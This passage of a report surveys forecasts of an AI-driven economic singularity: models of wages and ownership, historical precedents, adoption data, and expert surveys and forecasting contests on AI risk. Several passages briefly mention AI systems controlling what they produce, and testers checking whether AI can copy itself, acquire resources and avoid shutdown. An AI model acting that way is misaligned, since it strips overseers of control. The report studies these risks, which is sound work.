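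The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) repeats the exercise with newer figures. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six signs. It dropped two because they are hard to measure and a third, capital per unit of output, because it disagreed with him about the direction. Nordhaus expected this ratio to rise, whereas the lab thinks it would eventually fall because each machine would produce more. The lab also added indicators of its own and follows twelve in total. In July 2026 it rated six as neutral, including growth in output and productivity. Four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence, but the lab considered none of the evidence decisive.

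The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before current AI systems existed. The lab compares recent figures with each trend's 2010 level, so an old trend that simply continues can count as strong evidence. These ratings are therefore poor evidence that AI has changed anything.

Productivity is a more direct test. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. New figures had shown that the economy added far fewer jobs than first reported while output kept growing. But one good year is not enough to establish a new trend, and in July his lab's tracker showed no break in labour productivity.

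### What happens to wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages depend on the pace of automation relative to investment in machines. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. As machines take over tasks, displaced workers move into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. Investment in machines raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, some workers have to compete directly with machines, and a worker then earns no more than it would cost to use a machine for the same job. This can happen while many tasks still need people.

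Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, but never all of them | Rise for ever, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
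| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

Output grows about ten times as fast in the aggressive case as under business as usual. The household in the model supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it becomes richer even as its wages collapse, but a cleaner with no savings would lose almost all her income.

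Other assumptions lead to different outcomes. Wages could collapse even if a shortage of minerals or other fixed resources halted growth, whereas automated research could raise the earnings of both workers and owners. If society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars might earn more and more while most people's work lost its value.

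In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful result for wages but not for labour's share of income. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which the economy can grow without. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. No one pays a worker more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace her, so wages stop rising with output. As computing power keeps growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second. All the human brains alive today might perform about 10²⁸.

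Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If their share drops from 60% to 6% while the economy grows twentyfold, their total pay doubles. Restrepo proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so together they must earn at least that much. Particular groups can still end up worse off. Wages adjust gradually if computing power is the main limit on automation, but a skill can suddenly lose much of its value if the main limit is the invention of new algorithms.

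The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But workers who left to farm without AGI would also need land, and they might have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails in that case, but replies that wages and income from land would still rise in total, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who own none of these other factors, such as tenant farmers with no land of their own.

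Restrepo also finds no singularity, even when AI does all the research. Output then grows faster than computing power, but at a steady rate. This result follows largely from his assumption that the growth of computing power is set in advance. His model therefore leaves out the feedback that drives the explosion in GATE, where extra output funds faster growth in computing power.

A newer model, in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate* (2026), divides workers into three groups. Wages fall in absolute terms for people whose work AI can replace, because they have to match its price. A translator who keeps her job would still be paid less if machine translation became cheaper. Pay rises in line with the economy for workers whom AI neither replaces nor directly helps, and it rises even more for those who build AI or work alongside it. In this model, someone without capital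 could do very well or very badly, depending on her occupation.

### Who owns the machines

If labour's share of income approaches zero, what people can buy depends mostly on what they own or what owners give them. Aghion and colleagues suggest that differences in ownership could also widen the gap between countries. Rich countries could afford the most capable machines and use them to invent new products, while poorer ones focused on catching up.

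Even the human owners might not keep the gains. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes several possible futures. In one, AI remains a tool that needs human thinking, and inequality rises for a while before returning towards its earlier level. In another, transformative AI arrives and the economy no longer needs human thought. Growth speeds up until physical capital becomes the bottleneck, but AI captures an increasing share of the economy and people gain nothing from the faster growth. That outcome requires AI systems to control what they produce. If shareholders kept control, they would receive the income.

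### Politics and conflict

Restrepo suggests paying a universal income out of the gains, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Either policy could support people who own nothing. But his model doesn't include a parliament, courts or lobbyists, so it can't show whether a government would adopt such a policy or keep it. Workers whose labour is no longer needed couldn't press for it by striking, and a small group of owners would have the money to campaign against it.

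The models also leave out rivalry. GATE's developers list the strategic behaviour of AI companies among its omissions, since a single planner makes every investment for the common good. Korinek and Suh find that slower automation could bring workers large gains at the cost of some output. In a model, one government can make that choice, but a real government would have to consider whether its rivals would slow down too.

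Some economists have included danger in their models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) mentions a model by Charles Jones that weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction, and one by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best by adopting a dangerous technology gradually. These models show what a sensible society would choose, but competing companies and armies may act very differently.

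Conflict could also undo the growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) suggests that the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits may make its harms arrive sooner. Growth takes off only after machines take over nearly every task, but an attacker can do harm by breaking one essential part of the economy, for example by using a capable AI system to hack the financial system.

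## History: what earlier technological upheavals suggest

Nobody can yet test the economists' models on an economy full of capable AI. Earlier technological upheavals provide real cases, but people have used them to support opposite forecasts. Some infer that the world economy could start doubling every few weeks, while others expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did.

### Growth modes

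Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. He took estimates of world output going back two million years and looked for curves that fitted them. His preferred curve combines three "growth modes":

| Mode | Became dominant | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
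|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 2 million BC | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

In this model, the date for industry looks late because the old and new modes overlap for a long time, and industry contributes the larger share only from 2020.

Hanson calculated that if another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, output would grow more than a millionfold in a year.

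The narrow range makes this forecast look more reliable than it is. The forecast is based on only three jumps, and for one of them Hanson had to compare human economic growth with the growth of animal brains. A second curve fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it put the next doubling time anywhere between 18 days and four years. His estimates of when the jump would come ran from 1963 to 2162, and three of the dates had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000. The early data are also thin, as he had to infer output for the whole period before 10,000 BC from two population estimates. A growth modeller commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought such data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate". In the abstract of another version of his paper, Hanson wrote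 only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

Hanson also checked what his curves would have predicted in 1900. The second curve forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred curve forecast only 22-fold. The preferred curve's equations also imply that output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020, and faster after that, but the world economy still takes about 20 years to double.

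A century of fairly steady growth doesn't rule out a singularity, because growth had been fairly steady for much longer before 1700 and then sped up. But we can learn little from this history about whether growth will jump again, when, or by how much.

### Wages in the industrial revolution

Growth of this kind may take a long time to reach workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared British output per worker with average real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Wages then began to catch up, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

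Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a lot of capital. This pushed the return on capital from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and once there were enough machines and buildings to make full use of the technology, wages rose along with output. In Korinek and Suh's model of AI, wages similarly depend on whether investment keeps up with technology.

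Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer output data and found a much smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in earnings. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose only 15.9% and workers' earnings only 11.6%. Britain's population was also growing about three times as fast as before 1770, which in earlier times would probably have cut real wages by about a quarter.

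The two economists disagree more sharply about labour's share of national income. Allen estimates that it fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60%. The difference comes largely from prices. A worker's living standard depends on the price of what she buys, but labour's share depends on the price of what the economy produces. Cotton cloth was getting much cheaper, so a spinner's wage could keep pace with the value of output even though it bought her little more food. Crafts also finds that profits took a growing share of income, but mainly at the expense of landlords.

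Crafts has the better case on labour's share, because he used price data that weren't available to Allen. Even on his figures, though, output per worker grew 1.6 times as much as workers' earnings between 1770 and 1840.

The eventual recovery in wages is weak evidence about a singularity. British mill owners still needed people to run the machines, so more machines meant more demand for workers. If AI could do nearly every job, new investment might not raise demand for workers. The industrial revolution was also slow, with output per worker growing by less than 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770.

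### How long the Factory Acts took

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, and many of the workers in the mills that copied it were children. In 1784, after an outbreak of fever at a mill near Manchester, local doctors warned about the children's long hours and night work. Parliament then took decades to respond effectively:

- **1802:** It limited apprentices in the mills to 12 hours' work a day, but left enforcement to unpaid local visitors.
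- **1819:** It banned children under nine from cotton mills, again without a workable system of inspection.
- **1833:** It extended the ban to most textile mills, limited children under 13 to nine hours a day, and created four paid inspectors for about 3,000 mills.
- **1847:** It limited women and people under 18 to ten hours a day.

Effective enforcement began 62 years after Cromford opened. Ignorance explains only the first 13 years of the delay. For most of the rest, mill owners warned that shorter hours would ruin them, and the workers had no vote.

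### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments may also act late because they don't know what to prevent. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that harms often become visible only once a technology is in wide use, after people have built businesses, habits and other technologies around it.

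CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, show how a technology can become harder to control before its dangers are known. Chemists developed them in 1928 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. In 1974 two scientists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Stopping their use in 1930 would have affected a few factories, but by the time governments agreed to cut production in 1987, they had to deal with a worldwide industry.

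Faster progress makes the dilemma worse if a technology spreads faster but its harms take just as long to appear. Suppose a new kind of AI tutor slows children's learning, and researchers need five years to detect the effect. If the tutor gains a million pupils a year, five million will have used it by then. If it gains ten million a year, 50 million will have used it, and schools may have dismissed many of the teachers who could replace it.

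Speed can also help. AI might detect the harm sooner by analysing school records, and a company can withdraw a faulty model much faster than a government can replace every refrigerator. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Software may meet that standard in its early years, but it no longer does once a country's schools or banks can't operate without it. The outcome therefore depends on whether detection and correction speed up as much as adoption does, and laws, elections and long-term health studies are particularly hard to speed up.

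### A century of events in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse try to show what such a mismatch would be like by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States starts its atomic bomb project in October 1926 and drops a bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The first people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

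If everything sped up equally, including people, only the dates would change. The danger comes from uneven acceleration. In a second version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, the century has its normal length and amount of new technology, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, US regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice of the meeting.

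The second version is more convincing. A diplomatic crisis consists mostly of people thinking and replying to one another, so it would not shrink to 31 hours if people still thought at their usual speed. But Kennedy's deadline depended partly on how soon the Soviet missiles in Cuba would be ready to fire. Faster construction would have given him less time, though probably not ten times less. Neither version is evidence that such a speed-up will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their separate argument for it on how fast the total amount of AI research work is growing, and they expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

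One response is to leave most problems until a superintelligence can help, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some of them. If AI will soon be far better than people at searching for new drugs, investing heavily in searching by hand now will bring only a short-lived benefit. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which would probably arrive late in the process.

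In their view, other problems can't wait because they would arrive before the help does. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a government. If the group succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask that system to restore the old constitution.

The best chance to deal with a problem sometimes comes long before the problem does. Treaties take years to negotiate, and voters may have to wait years to replace a bad leader. Rivals may also be able to strike a bargain only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and wealth that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them had built it, that country would have no reason to agree to share, and it would have a strong reason to break any earlier bargain. MacAskill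 and Moorhouse acknowledge that making a promise to share credible would be very hard.

Advice also helps only if leaders take it. Politicians can already consult impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for their loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start using AI advice early, and want rules to keep access to it from being limited to a few people.

### Electricity and "normal technology"

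In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They reject the idea that society will have to absorb a century of change in a decade. They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, developing useful products and adopting them, and each stage has its own speed limits. A hospital might buy a system that reads scans in seconds, but it still has to train its staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for a mistake.

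IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* summarises an argument that uses electricity as a precedent. According to that argument, electric generators had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was. A single shaft still drove all the machines through belts, so the machines had to stand in line with it. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. That took new buildings, new skills and a generation of managers willing to try it.

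Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified and partly limited the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, since cars and social media also had effects that few people foresaw. They also distinguished deployment from use, noting that almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% used them on any given day. They did not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because better software can't remove obstacles outside the software. In a footnote, though, they accepted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved.

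In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that slow adoption protects jobs better than it protects security. A bank may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use AI to attack the bank without first retraining a workforce. As in the original essay, they propose strengthening society's defences against misuse. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had made measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement the first item on a new research agenda in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they still expected human and organisational change to set the pace.

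### AI adoption in 2026

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely, partly because surveys count different things. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. This kind of figure, 55.9% for that month, covers businesses in the transaction records of the payments company Ramp, which are not a random sample of American firms (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader group and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Its figure rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it had reached 40.7% (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

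That is fast growth, but many of these firms may use AI very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, a useful but hardly revolutionary gain. Similarly, in the Census Bureau's survey from last winter, 95.7% of firms reported no change in employment because of AI, and the rest were almost evenly divided between increases and cuts (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

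The share of firms using AI may therefore be a poor comparison with electricity. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. Those figures measure how much work the motors did, so the nearest equivalent for AI would be the share of work hours in which people use it. Narayanan has put that share at 0.5% to 3.5%, when about 40% of American adults used the technology. On this measure, AI was still at an early stage.

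These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how AI has spread so far. They are much weaker evidence against a singularity, because most people who expect one also expect only modest economic effects until AI can do nearly all of a job. The surveys on jobs and productivity also predate the most capable AI agents of late 2026.

A singularity might begin without wide adoption of AI. Recursive self-improvement could happen inside a few AI companies, which are the quickest to adopt their own products. Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's code by May 2026, when most businesses hadn't started using AI. Slow adoption elsewhere might delay the effects on wages and public services, but it would not stop those companies from building a much more capable system.

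### What an analogy can prove

Earlier upheavals show that some outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are with AI. Growth has become more than 100 times faster before, workers have waited decades for a large share of the gains, and a parliament has left a known harm almost unchecked for half a century.

A forecast based on history depends largely on which past cases the forecaster thinks AI resembles. Someone who compares AI with farming and industry will expect a huge jump in growth, while someone who compares it with electricity will expect decades of gradual change. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether to focus on the long-term acceleration or the recent stagnation in growth rates. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI the same kind of thing as earlier technologies.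 The objection is sound, because the first few years of a slow transformation and of a fast one could look very similar.

How well an earlier upheaval predicts the effects of AI depends partly on whether the causes of its outcome are still present. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and learn new ways of working. AI now faces the same delay because people decide how to use it. If AI systems could plan the reorganisation, train the staff and write the new software themselves, much of that delay would disappear. Construction, safety trials and legislation would still take time, and people who distrusted the machines could still refuse to use them.

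Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone living at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Similarly, they don't try to describe what comes after the world of advanced but controllable AI that they expect. Their case is a reason to doubt that a singularity will come soon, but it doesn't forecast what society would be like after one.

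## Surveys and forecasting contests: what experts expect and how often they were right

A forecaster can ask people who know the technology what they expect instead of relying on a historical precedent. Enough of their forecasts can now be checked to judge how well they predict what AI can do, but very few of those forecasts are about its effects on society.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has run its survey of AI researchers four times. In the latest survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median answer was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formally validating the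 result could take several years.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, asking in detail about good and bad outcomes from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

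AI Impacts also asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few high answers can produce a gap like that. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 10, 50 and 80%, the median would be 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%. The mean would be 16.2%, or only 4% without the last two people. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but it wouldn't change if the most worried person moved from 80% to 99%.

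The survey question covered both human extinction and disempowerment, in which people might survive but have no say over their future. Headlines reduced the survey to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

### What difference the wording makes

AI Impacts asked other participants a narrower version of the extinction question, about a disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster in general. Yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The means were closer, at 19.4% for the narrower question and 16.2% for the general one. People tend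 to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Another group, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but AI Impacts notes that these questions have always produced very different answers.

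Little more than a year after the 2022 survey, the predicted date for all tasks had moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier. A larger and broader sample may explain some of the change, but researchers with a firm basis for a date would not have moved it so far.

### Who answers

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Most of the groups it compared responded at similar rates, which eases concern about bias by characteristics such as country or career stage. But this comparison can't show whether researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond than colleagues of the same age and nationality who don't. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey.

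People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and their average answer before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference from the survey's result to who chose to attend, though the wording had changed slightly and AI had advanced since the survey.

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero, according to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99%, according to Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to explain this disagreement and found that many knew little about AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, for example, and the experts who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least worried.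 This could be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or equally because people who are already worried are the ones who study them.

Researchers' expectations also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems, but they may also be biased because they have chosen to work at firms whose value depends on rapid progress.

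### A contest that changed few minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether experts would agree more after hearing each other's best arguments. The 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate and disease, as well as "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, read other teams' arguments and revised their numbers. The institute gave prizes for doing well. Because it couldn't wait until 2100 to judge forecasts about that year, it rewarded people on distant questions for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

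After four months of discussion, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers had hoped to combine the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill into a single good estimate, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this did not happen. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group had materially changed the other's estimates.

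The institute then brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change someone's mind. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

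The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as through a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. So they disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe could come this century. Events before 2030 can do little to settle that, because the sceptics can always reply that no capable system has yet done harm on that scale.

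### The continuing expert panel

The institute now also runs a standing panel, LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

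Two surveys from the summer of 2026 are directly relevant to a singularity because panellists made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The table gives median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

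| Outcome | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expect rapid progress to make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. They also gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Yet they expected life satisfaction to hardly change. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were 5.5 to 5.6 whatever happened to AI. Panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor Covid-19 had moved this average much. Some doubted that people would share the new wealth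 widely, or feared that many would lose their sense of purpose.

*Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave the rapid case a 23% chance by 2030, but the figure is not a probability of rapid progress. As a reader pointed out, panellists were asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, and therefore that most would not, would answer 23%. So would a forecaster who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that no one would.

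### What economists expect

Economists came late to this kind of survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) asked leading economists what they predict and why, and compared their answers with those of people in the AI industry, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public. The institute wrote the working paper with researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities.

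LEAP's newer forecasts, from June and July 2026, come from a panel that includes economists. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Growth in developing economies is expected to rise much less, from 4.4% in 2025 to close to 6% in 2050. Some panellists thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and cut off the usual route out of poverty.

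Growth of 5% would be remarkable by recent standards but far short of a singularity. The median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance to growth of 10% or more in advanced economies. These figures assume that machines have equalled the best human workers for 20 years, yet Epoch AI's GATE model produces far faster growth from much less automation. So either the panel expects severe bottlenecks, of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, or it has not followed the assumption of rapid progress to its conclusion, and the forecasts alone don't show which.

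### Smaller disasters and slow institutions

The gap between superforecasters and specialists disappears when the disaster is smaller. LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Panellists most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the causes. Superforecasters evidently think serious harm from AI is likely, but doubt that it would grow large enough to kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone stopped it.

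Another panel was far more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see how the group answered, and answer again. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. LEAP's experts gave at most a 25% chance that an event causing as few as 50 deaths, or the same financial loss, would happen by 2031.

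Some of this difference is only apparent, because the 18 risks overlap and a single cyberattack might count under several of them. Asking about dangers one at a time also tends to raise the total, for the same reason that mentioning a loss of control raised estimates in the AI Impacts survey. But much of the difference probably reflects who was on each panel, and a government that consulted only one panel would get a very different idea of the danger depending on which it chose.

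In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

### Early dates and Kurzweil's record

Early forecasts of a singularity have a poor record. In 1965, I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000, but none did. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended, but it is 25 years wide.

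The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many more forecasts than either. His 1999 book described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. He later judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, gave the same predictions to volunteers, who rated fewer than half of them true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half of them outright false.

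Kurzweil often foresaw what a technology would be able to do but overestimated how much people would use it. For example, he expected that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition became good after that date, but most people still type. His best-known predictions, human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, are still unresolved.

### Forecasts of ability have mostly been too cautious

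In recent years forecasters have more often made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers are now known. Four were about AI's results in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On these four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

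In March 2025, Todd, a writer on AI, argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He later scored forecasts from the following 18 months and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd himself had predicted faster progress than most, but he also underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one forecast that proved wrong almost immediately.

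| What people were forecasting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, specialists 8.6% | It did so in July 2025 |
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
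| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because they all resulted from language models improving faster than people expected. The superforecasters' answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, but only if the tournament questions were unrelated.

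Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast now looks much more accurate than the AI Impacts survey's date of 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having a new idea.

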